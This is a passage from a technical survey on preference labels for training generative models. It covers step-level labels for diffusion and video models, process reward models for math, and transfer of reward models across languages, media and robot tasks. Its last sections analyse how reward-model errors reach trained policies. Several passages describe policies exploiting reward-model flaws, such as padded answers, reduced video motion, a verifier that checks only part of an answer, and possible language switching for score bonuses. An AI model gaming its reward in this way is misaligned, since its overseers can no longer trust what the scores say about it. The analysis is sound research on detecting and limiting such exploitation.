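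Let $d_t$ be the winner's lead over the loser in log-probability at step $t$, relative to the starting model. DPO on the whole path would use $-\log\sigma(\beta\sum_t d_t)$, which depends only on the winner's total lead. The step-by-step version applies the path's label to each of the $T$ steps and averages $-\log\sigma(\beta T d_t)$ over them. By Jensen's inequality, that average is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original. But the average is small only when the winner leads at every step. With $\beta = 1$ and two steps with leads of 3 and −1, the original loss is 0.13 and the step-by-step loss is 1.06, nearly all of it from the second step.

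### When the order reverses

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that the value of a noisy image is the average reward of all the pictures that could still develop from it:

$$r_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\mid x_t\big]$$

The finished picture is only one draw from that range. Suppose two noisy images lead to pictures with average scores of 6.0 and 5.8, and chance in the remaining steps moves each score by about 0.3. The worse image then produces the better picture 32% of the time. The researchers show pairs whose order reverses between an intermediate step and the end, under two reward models, but they don't report how often this happens.

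Reversals of this kind are close to random label error, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it. They should also become rarer towards the end, when little is left to chance. Late steps have a different problem, because the final label may depend on something they didn't affect. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cat jumping on a dog. The preferred picture has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, so copying the label to the late steps rewards the merged leg.

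Such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, the public set of picture comparisons that most of these studies use. According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), automatic scorers rate nearly half of the winners as less beautiful than the losers, and about 40% as a worse match for the prompt. Over 70% score worse on at least one of the two. These scorers make mistakes, but a winner's label still seems to contain little information about any single quality.

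### Judging the steps themselves

Ren and colleagues replace the inherited label with a new comparison at each step they train on. Their method, TailorPO, makes two candidates from the same noisy image, estimates the finished picture from each, and uses an ordinary image reward model to choose between the estimates. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the average aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.66, compared with 6.46 for D3PO, which copies the final label to every step. The same scorer guided the training and measured the result, so over-optimization could explain some of the gain, although ten human raters also preferred TailorPO's pictures.

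Most of TailorPO's advantage may come from starting both candidates from the same noisy image, rather than from its labels. With step-by-step ranking alone, the score was 6.40, no better than D3PO's. It rose to 6.69 when the candidates also shared a starting image. Sharing the image removes a part of the training signal that comes from the difference between starting images and can push the generator towards the lower-ranked candidate.

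The method also depends on estimating the finished picture accurately. With 12 of the 20 steps left, the estimated aesthetic score was off by 5% on average for the original generator and by 13% after long training. Ren and colleagues argue that only the order of the two candidates matters, but they didn't measure how often the error changes that order, and two candidates from the same noisy image may differ by less than 5%.

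SPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses a judge built for noisy images. At each step, the generator makes four candidates from one noisy image. The judge, a "step-aware preference model" that also receives the noise level, picks the best and the worst for training. One of the four, chosen at random, goes on to the next step. The researchers trained the judge on inherited labels by adding equal noise to both pictures in each Pick-a-Pic pair and keeping the original winner. SPO therefore still assumes that a preference between finished images holds for their noisy versions, but it does so in training the judge rather than the generator.

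The latent reward model in the 2025 paper relies on the same assumption but uses a diffusion model as the judge, since diffusion models already work with noisy images. To make the assumption more likely to hold, the researchers kept only pairs whose winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and was not much uglier, which left about a third of the 512,000 pairs with a winner. The table shows results for two generators. GenEval automatically tests whether the objects, numbers, colors and positions in an image match the prompt.

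| Training | Aesthetic score, SD 1.5 | GenEval, SD 1.5 | Aesthetic score, SDXL | GenEval, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.47 | 42.6 | 5.92 | 49.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.60 | 43.8 | 5.94 | 57.8 |
| SPO | 5.93 | 40.5 | 6.34 | 50.5 |
| Latent reward model | 5.95 | 48.4 | 6.36 | 59.3 |

SPO made pictures more attractive but hardly improved their match to the prompt, and made it worse for SD 1.5. The candidates it compares share a layout, so the generator learns little about layout from them, and SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the process. The inherited labels in Diffusion-DPO did teach SDXL to follow prompts. In a human comparison on SDXL, SPO beat Diffusion-DPO 58% of the time on visual appeal and 53% on general preference.

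The latent reward model did best on both the aesthetic score and GenEval. Without the filter, its aesthetic score for SD 1.5 fell to 5.77 and its GenEval score to 45.7, so cleaner inherited labels explain part of the gain. The strictest filter raised the aesthetic score to 6.39 but left GenEval at 45.8, so the choice of filter also affects which qualities the generator learns. Training on only the noisiest steps kept nearly all of the improvement, while training on only the cleanest steps left GenEval below the untrained generator's score.

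The table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because all three step-level methods also trained on new pictures from the current generator, whereas Diffusion-DPO used a fixed collection. The papers' results also conflict on whether an ordinary image scorer can judge steps. When Liang and colleagues replaced their noise-aware judge with the scorer PickScore, the trained generator did worse than the untrained one on three of four measures, including PickScore. But TailorPO also used PickScore as the judge, and it improved the PickScore of its pictures.

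### Keeping the final label

*Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. It keeps the label on the finished picture, where people put it, and uses each step to estimate that picture. The method, DDE, adds noise to a labelled picture, has the network estimate the finished picture in one jump, and compares the estimate with the original. Training moves the estimate closer to the preferred picture and away from the rejected one.

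From the two equations for the noisy image and the estimate, it follows that

$$\lVert x_0 - \hat x_0\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is Diffusion-DPO's error multiplied by a number that depends on the step, so DDE in effect changes how much each step counts. It also adds a correction for the steps before $t$, based on running averages. According to Shi and colleagues, the multiplier weakens training at the noisiest steps and the correction weakens it at the cleanest ones, so the middle steps count most.

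For SD 1.5, an automatic score for matching the prompt rose from 3.20 to 3.41, compared with 3.31 when every step counted equally. For SDXL, the difference was much smaller: the score rose from 3.66 to 3.72, compared with 3.70 under equal weighting. In a version that applied the final label directly to the noisy image at step $t$, the SD 1.5 score dropped to 3.17, below the untrained generator's. The researchers take this as evidence that preferring a picture doesn't imply that the path to it was better. But equal weighting also copies the label to every step, and it raised the score, so the failure may be specific to the version that labeled the noisy image directly. The finding that middle steps matter most also conflicts with the latent reward model's results, which favored the noisiest steps.

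### One label for five seconds of video

Videos have parts that people can judge directly. Wu and colleagues had annotators compare five-second clips in three ways. In the first, the two clips in each pair were generated from independent noise, and the pair received one label. Annotators tended to prefer clips with little movement because these had fewer visible faults. On a set of prompts about human action, training with DPO on these labels lowered dynamic degree, the measure of movement used earlier, from 83.7 to 72.6. Training on human judgments of whole videos can therefore reduce movement, as training on image scorers can.

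In the second, the researchers partly covered a real video with noise and restored it twice, producing two clips with the same motion but different details. Each matched pair also received one label. In the third, called DenseDPO, annotators labelled each second of a matched pair separately. In more than 60% of these pairs, each clip won at least one second. The DenseDPO loss gives each segment's lead the sign of that segment's label, then adds up the leads, ignoring ties.

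The table shows scores from VisionReward, the video reward model described earlier. Labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took annotators about as long as labelling 30,000 whole pairs.

| Labels used for DPO | Match to text | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| One per clip, independent pairs | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
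| One per clip, matched pairs | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Majority vote of the segments | 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| One per segment | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| One per segment, 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| One per segment, 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |
| One per segment, half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |

As a control, the majority vote combined each clip's segment labels into one label, and the results were almost the same as with ordinary clip labels. If the benefit had come from annotators judging short segments more carefully, the combined labels should have preserved it. The gain therefore came from knowing which seconds were better.

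If there were no ties, a mixed five-second pair would have one or two seconds that went against the majority. With 60% of pairs mixed, copying the majority's label to every second would reverse roughly 12–24% of the segment labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels damaged visual quality and movement less than the majority vote did. This fits the theory that errors tied to the content do more harm than random ones, although the real data contained many ties and the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

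The flip test also checks the formula for random errors. By that formula, a set of labels with 20% flipped is equivalent to a clean set about 36% as large. Yet the flipped set gave better results on all four measures than a clean set half as large, perhaps because the smaller set also had fewer different videos. With 40% flipped, the results were much worse, but on every measure except movement they were still better than with no training.

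Judgments of parts can also improve a judgment of the whole. Judgments by OpenAI's o3 model matched human labels on 70% of one-second segments but only 53% of five-second clips, barely better than guessing. Taking a majority vote of its segment judgments raised the match on clips to 71%.

### Steps of a solution and its final answer

A program can label a whole mathematical solution by checking its final answer. Before 2023, developers usually trained verifiers on that label. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step, which improved results by about 8%. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers looked for ways to derive step labels from final answers.

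*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method of labeling a step. A language model continues the solution from that step eight times. The step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Alternatively, its label is the share of continuations that do.

Labeling a step correct when at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer measures the chance of eventual success, which can differ from correctness. Suppose a step is right, but the problem is so hard that each continuation succeeds only 10% of the time. All eight fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and the step is then wrongly labeled incorrect. Now suppose a step is wrong, but 10% of continuations repair the mistake or reach the answer by luck. That step is labeled correct 57% of the time, as often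 as the right one. These errors depend on the problem and on the model that continues it, so more data of the same kind won't remove them.

The researchers trained reward models of the same size on three kinds of step label and evaluated them on two tests. ProcessBench measures whether a model finds the first wrong step. In the other test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on that solution's final answer.

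| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers, through continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| An AI judge that reads each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third as many examples. The order was reversed on the best-of-eight test, though the differences were small and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored higher (66.2%) than all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty steps. This favors a reward model that predicts success over one that penalizes the faults.

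Continuation labels remain useful as a check on other labels. The researchers kept only the solutions for which the AI judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, a model trained on this subset matched one trained on the full set of AI-judged labels. Their final model of this size, trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on the best-of-eight test.

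### What a label on the whole can teach

These are all cases of multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to collections, called bags, and the learner has to work out the values of the items, called instances. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied this to reward learning. The bag is a whole sequence of actions and its label is a total score, which in the simplest case is the sum of unseen rewards for the steps:

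$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. A learner that fits this equation treats the label as a fact about the total. Copying the label treats it as a fact about every step.

Suppose each solution has two steps, and steps of kinds A, B and C are worth 5, 1 and 0 points. A developer has nine solutions made of A and C (5 points each), nine of B and C (1 point each), and one of A and B (6 points). If the developer gives each step its solution's total and then averages by kind, C scores 3 and B scores 1.5. C scores higher only because it appears with A more often. Solving for the step values that add up to the totals gives the correct 5, 1 and 0. Without the one solution that combines A and B, though, values of 4, 0 and 1 would also fit, which would rank C above B, and adding more copies of the other solutions wouldn't rule those values out.

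The value of a part may depend on what came before it. In one simulated task used by Early and colleagues, entering a treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key. They gave the reward model a memory of earlier steps, and agents trained on its rewards could perform as well as agents with access to the true rewards. The labels came from known formulas, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's overall judgments can be divided into rewards for each step as well.

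Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that final outcomes can be enough to train a policy. Under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels by a factor that is at most polynomial in the number of steps. They also prove that, if a developer can check answers or run continuations, the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much a step changes the expected result, can serve as an optimal reward for steps. If continuations succeed 60% of the time before a step and 20% after it, the step's advantage is −0.4. A correct step in a hard problem, where continuations succeed 10% of the time both before and after it, gets zero instead of being wrongly marked as an error.

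This is compatible with the poor results of continuation labels on ProcessBench. The theorem concerns finding a policy that gets good outcomes, and such a policy may produce steps that a mathematician would reject. ProcessBench tests whether each step is valid, which the outcome alone doesn't determine. Detailed labels can still be useful to a developer with a limited budget, because a polynomial factor can be large. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 400 for a picture made in 20 steps.

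Developers can also set up the comparison so that the label on the whole applies to a part. LongCat-Video's developers did this by varying the randomness at a single step. TailorPO and SPO similarly benefit from starting their candidates from the same noisy image. But each comparison then trains the generator on only one step, and the candidates may be too alike for a judge to tell apart. For SDXL, Liang and colleagues had to let the candidates develop for four steps before comparing them.

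## Do judgments carry over to other languages, to pictures and to other robot tasks?

There are many preference labels for English answers but few for Turkish answers, answers about pictures, or a robot's new task. Researchers have tried reusing existing labels in all three cases, usually with at least partial success.

### Rewards from another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them, unchanged, to improve policies that write in another. They tested summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. They had human ratings in every language, so they could compare each transferred reward model with one trained on the target language.

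They improved the policies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Native or advanced speakers then compared some of the results with the starting model's answers. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, and in the best cases foreign reward models led to win rates above 70%. Yet many of these reward models were only modestly better than simple baselines at predicting human ratings, on which people often disagree.

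In some cases, a reward model trained on ratings in another language produced a better policy than one trained on ratings in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy can't easily exploit the quirks of a reward model from another language. For example, a Spanish reward model might overvalue certain Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can learn to use, but that policy will hardly ever write the German words that a German reward model might overvalue.

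The evidence for this explanation is weak. Policies trained with foreign reward models won much less often when the native reward model was the judge, but the native policy had been trained to score well on that same model, so it would have an advantage anyway. The researchers also trained a reward model on translated source ratings, which should bring back the exploitable words, but the average win rate fell only from 58.8% to 57.5%, and translation errors could account for that. Simple word counts explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and almost as much, 63%, in other languages.

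A later experiment found an advantage for English in the reward models themselves, before any policy was optimized against them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then tested the models on translated benchmark pairs. In all four languages, the English-trained models had higher average accuracy than the models trained on the target language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

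Most of the English-trained models' advantage came from mathematics and code, where it averaged 11.7 points. It averaged 1.5 points across chat, difficult chat and safety, and on ordinary Chinese chat the English-trained models did 11 to 14 points worse. Machine translation may have damaged the mathematics and code in the training pairs. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that English training changes a multilingual model's internal representations least. They found that Korean training changed the representations most, which fits this explanation, but their measurements don't show that the change caused the lower accuracy.

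The English-trained reward model's advantage carried over to policies. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers, and ran DPO on those pairs. Labels from the English-trained reward model produced better policies than labels from the target-language reward model in three languages, and equally good ones in Chinese.

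Transfer from English to other languages is still far from complete. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese on the same benchmark. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English Reddit answers and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Accuracy was 57–68%, on average about six points above the untrained model. *mR3* (2025) reports that newer reward models still did worse in other languages than in English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two even newer judges beat earlier results on translated pairs.

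Transfer also depends on how strong the model already is in the target language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that preferences learned in English helped in most languages, but less in those where the model started out weak. This may also explain why, in safety training, *MPO* (2025) got better results with the score gap between good and bad answers in the model's dominant language than with the gap in another language.

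It is hard to predict which source language will work best. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, English was usually a good choice. A reward model's accuracy on the target language's ratings barely correlated with how much it improved a policy (rank correlation 0.1), and neither grammatical similarity nor the amount of pretraining text predicted success.

Many of these tests also use inherited labels. When researchers translate a benchmark into Korean and keep its English labels, they can't detect cases where Korean speakers would prefer the other answer. The human comparisons by Wu and colleagues avoid this problem, but they cover only summaries and general dialogue. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer on tasks that depend on culture.

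### Correct rankings with shifted scores

A reward model can rank answers correctly within every language and still score the same answer higher in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models and four prompted AI judges score the same professionally translated content in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

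To see why preference accuracy misses this, write the reward as a quality score plus a bonus for the language of the answer:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_{\text{language}(y)}$$

The bonus cancels when both answers are in the same language, but not when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold. On safety prompts, one reward model had 93% preference accuracy in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

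The bonus also remains if a policy can choose its language. With a weak KL penalty, even a small bonus could change that choice. Zhou and colleagues warn that policies might learn to switch languages for this reason, but they didn't train one to test this. The scores were higher where the models were less certain about the text, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect.

### From text to answers about pictures

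A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns a picture into the same kind of vectors its language model uses for words, so the language model can process the picture and the text as one sequence. A reward model built on a vision-language model can therefore score answers about a picture even if it was trained only on pairs of text answers.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested how well this works by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on one preference set at a time. The table shows preference accuracy on three benchmarks of answers about pictures. The last column covers the part of VL-RewardBench that tests whether a judge notices hallucinations, meaning claims the picture doesn't support.

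| Training set | Kind | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward, 200,000 pairs | with images | 89.4% | 61.7% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| MMPR, 2 million | with images | 64.1% | 69.8% | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | with images | 72.4% | 65.3% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| Olmo 2, 378,000 | text only | 80.0% | 71.4% | 59.8% | 57.6% |
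| UltraFeedback, 63,000 with the widest score gaps | text only | 82.3% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 62.6% |

The text sets did as well as some of the image sets on the first two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the large amount of mathematics and safety material in the text sets. They conclude that text can match image data on average, and report overall scores of 71.5 for the UltraFeedback pairs and 64.0 for MMPR. But a plain average of the three accuracies is slightly higher for MMPR (70.9) than for UltraFeedback (68.9), so the conclusion depends on how the benchmarks are combined.

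The results for hallucinations are much clearer. To detect a hallucination, a judge has to compare the answer with the picture. It can't learn to do this from text pairs, which contain no pictures, just as a reward model can't learn about flicker from photographs.

Adding image labels to the text sets didn't improve the model's judgment of plain text, and a language model without an image encoder did better on the same text data.

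### Text first, pictures last

*MSRL* trains a reward model on text labels first and adds images and videos later. The model writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer, and earns a reward when its choice matches the label. After an introductory round on 40,000 examples with written reasons, the researchers trained it on 400,000 text pairs from a collection of about a million. They then used 20,000 pairs in which captions replaced the images or videos, and finally 20,000 pairs with the original images or videos.

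Between the last two stages, the researchers taught the model to apply its caption-based reasoning to pictures. The caption-trained model wrote several explanations for each example, and the researchers kept a confident one that agreed with the majority verdict. They then trained the model to produce both the caption and that explanation from the picture.

With 8 billion parameters, the full method scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a similar model trained only on image and video pairs. The researchers measured each stage's contribution by leaving it out:

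| Stage left out | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.9% | – |
| text pairs | 68.8% | 7.1 |
| caption pairs | 74.3% | 1.6 |
| transfer of explanations to pictures | 73.4% | 2.5 |
| image and video pairs | 72.6% | 3.3 |

The losses add up to 14.5 points, more than the total gain of 9.3, so the stages' effects partly overlap. The text stage contributed most, although leaving it out also removed the introductory round. The text stage added 12.7 points on general questions but only 4.8 on hallucinations, which is consistent with the BaseReward results.

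The model that skipped the last stage still beat the one trained only on image and video pairs. It relied on judgments of visual material indirectly, because the caption pairs had inherited their labels from those judgments.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, are more pessimistic about transfer to answers about video. On their benchmark, a judge trained only on text preferences scored 37.3%, and two trained on answers about images scored 47.9% and 49.8%. Each judge voted eight times per pair and a tied vote counted as wrong, so random votes would score about 36%. The text-trained judge was therefore close to guessing, and the other two were better. A scoring classifier trained on answers about images reached 58.9%, where guessing would score 50%.

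Wei and colleagues' training results also show some transfer. Training on 35,000 video pairs raised a generative reward model's score from 52.4% to 54.0%, and adding 210,000 pairs about images raised it to 59.3%. A scoring classifier reached 62.5% with the video pairs alone, and the image pairs added only 1.3 points.

### Copying labels between robot tasks

A robot's trajectory is a record of its situations and movements. Trajectories for pressing a button and for opening a window may have little in common, so a developer can't simply pair the most similar ones. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, matches trajectories by how each relates to the others in its own task.

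Let $x_i$ be the source trajectories, with labels for every pair, and $y_j$ the unlabelled target trajectories. The method uses optimal transport, which looks for the best way to match one collection with another. It chooses matching weights $T_{ij}$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ are distances within the source and target tasks. Two source trajectories that are far apart should match two target trajectories that are also far apart. The label for a target pair is then a weighted sum of the source labels,

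$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i \ne i'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

which the researchers rescale and round to zero or one.

Suppose two good button presses are 1 unit apart, two random attempts are 3 units apart, and the good presses are 10 units from the random attempts. If the window trajectories form a tight pair and a loose pair with similar distances, the matching labels the tight pair "good". But if successful window openings vary more than failures do, the matching reverses the labels, and the distances alone can't reveal the mistake.

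Some transferred labels will be wrong, so Liu and colleagues represent each reward as a normal distribution with mean $\hat r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, instead of a single number. Training adds the usual preference loss for the means to a smaller loss for rewards drawn at random from the distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat r + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

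Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1. Another term stops $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero. The aim is to make the rewards less sensitive to any one wrong label.

The researchers tested ten pairs of simulated tasks. The table shows the robot's success rate for five of the pairs and the average for all ten.

| Source and target task | Transferred labels correct | Success, true labels | Success, transferred labels | The same, with reward distributions |
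|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button, open window | 87.0% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Press button, close door | 78.0% | 94.8% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Close faucet, open drawer | 77.0% | 96.6% | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Place nut, move can | 70.0% | 35.6% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| Place nut, lift cube | 63.2% | 68.8% | 62.0% | 74.4% |
| Average of ten pairs | 74.9% | 83.8% | 71.2% | 78.1% |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, the full method achieved 93% of the average success rate obtained with true labels. Modelling the reward as a distribution accounted for 6.9 points of this. The full method did better than true labels on lifting the cube, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

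The "true" labels came from a program with access to the correct reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether human judgments transfer. The source data were also very simple. Each source task had four trajectories, two good and two random, which give six pairs, so the labels mainly had to show which group was better.

Transfer was generally more accurate between more similar tasks, and results were worse on simulated locomotion, where the tasks differ more. The source and target tasks must also allow the same set of robot actions. Adding a few true labels can help. On the window-opening task, five true labels and 95 transferred ones gave better results than 100 true labels with an ordinary reward model.

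### What successful transfers have in common

*Omni-Reward* tests transfer between several media. The researchers trained one pretrained model on different kinds of preference and tested it on nine kinds of output. The table shows accuracy when a tie is allowed as a third option.

| Output to judge | Trained on text answers | Trained on answers about images | Trained on generated images and videos | Trained on all |
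|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.3% | 74.5% | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Answers about images | 54.7% | 59.6% | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| Answers about videos | 66.4% | 66.8% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Answers about audio | 69.8% | 69.8% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Generated images | 45.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| Generated videos | 43.9% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Generated audio | 56.0% | 61.3% | 56.9% | 64.0% |
| Generated 3D objects | 49.7% | 51.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
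| Edited images | 54.2% | 56.3% | 60.3% | 59.0% |

Labels on text answers transferred well to answers about audio and video, but poorly to generated images. Labels on generated images and videos transferred to 3D objects, which the model received as pictures from several angles, but not to text answers. All the versions started from the same pretrained model, so a shared representation isn't enough for labels to transfer. The criterion for judging matters too. Answers about text or video should be correct and helpful, while a generated picture should look good and match its prompt. Generated audio is an exception, since labels on answers about images worked better for it than labels on generated images and videos.

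When people judge the source and target by the same criterion, one rule can fit both, and a shared pretrained representation makes training on the source more likely to find that rule. The successful transfers between languages and from text to answers about pictures had a common criterion and a shared representation. Reading text answers aloud keeps the words but changes what people value in them, so the criterion differs. PEARL has no pretrained representation to connect its tasks. It relies on matching distances between attempts, which works only if good and bad attempts form similar patterns in both tasks.

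## How much of the label error reaches the trained policy?

A developer can't determine how good the trained policy will be from a reward model's error rate on a fixed set of outputs. Training favors the highest-scoring outputs, which are often ones the reward model overrates. In experiments, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a policy could learn to exploit stopped or reversed it.

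### From an error in the score to an error in the policy

By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, overrating an output by $e$ points multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored output by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.3 points multiplies them by about 20. An error that is the same for every output to a prompt cancels out.

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed across the starting model's outputs, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The optimal policy then raises average quality by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$ and average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. If the variances are equal, only half of the rise in the score is real at any $\beta$, because a stronger penalty shrinks the real and false gains in the same proportion. In that case, the policy gains 71% as much quality as it would with an error-free reward at the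 same KL distance from the starting model.

The outcome can be worse if the error depends on quality. With a covariance of $c$ between the two, average quality changes by

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\beta}$$

This is negative when, on average, the reward model deducts more than one point for each extra point of real quality, and training then makes the policy worse.

### Choosing the best of 16

Best-of-n selection also favors overrated answers, even though it doesn't train the policy. Suppose again that quality and error are independent, each with a variance of one, so the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 2.50 points above average.

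Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead. The winner's true quality is therefore 1.25 points above average, compared with 1.77 for a reward model without errors. To reach 1.77 with the flawed reward model, the developer would need about 100 candidates instead of 16.

Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. With four, the error variance falls to a quarter and the winner's quality rises from 1.25 to 1.58. But if all four learned from the same inherited labels and make the same errors, the winner's quality stays at 1.25.

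Errors that follow a feature of the outputs do more damage in training than random ones. When the reward model overrates a single answer by accident, the policy learns nothing that earns it more reward on the next prompt. But if the reward model overrates a feature, the policy can earn extra reward by producing that feature on every prompt, and can exaggerate it beyond any output in the training data. For example, video models trained with HPSv3 as the reward produced videos with less motion.

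*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small task with this kind of flaw. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program or model called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. In this task, a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but an answer with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a perfect one, so the model earns no extra reward for getting the other five right.

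### Why a low average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, first released in 2024, that a reward model with a low error on its data can still lead to a bad policy. If the data cover every possible output, a low enough error does guarantee a good policy, but no single error level is low enough for every dataset. Adding a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem.

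A simple case shows why. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the judged outputs, and $p_{\min}$ the share of those outputs made up by the rarest one. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring output then loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

compared with the best choice. If the rarest output makes up 1% of the data, an average error of 0.01 allows a loss of a full point. If the data omit an output entirely, the bound gives no guarantee at all.

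Rare errors can also take over under a KL penalty, as in the earlier example of padded answers. If a flaw appears in a share $p$ of the starting model's outputs, the undeserved bonus that makes it appear in half of the trained policy's outputs is

$$\beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus for a flaw in one output in a thousand has to be 0.69 points, which adds only 0.0007 to the average error. For a flaw in one output in a million, the bonus has to be 1.38 points, which adds 0.0000014. A developer who measures average error on randomly drawn outputs would miss both.

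### When errors only slow learning

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how errors in preference labels affect the trained policy. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of people, labelled pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue answers. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained a smaller model on the resulting dataset with DPO. The same reward model then judged how often the trained model beat its starting version.

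When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% but did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the earlier formula for random flips, in which training needs 2.8 times as much data as it would with clean labels when 20% are flipped, 6.3 times as much at 30%, and an amount that grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels also did limited harm in the DenseDPO experiment on video.

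The researchers compared three kinds of error: random flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. But none of them depended on a feature such as length or brightness, so the experiment doesn't show that systematic errors are equally mild. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, as one would expect if the penalty shrinks real and false gains together.

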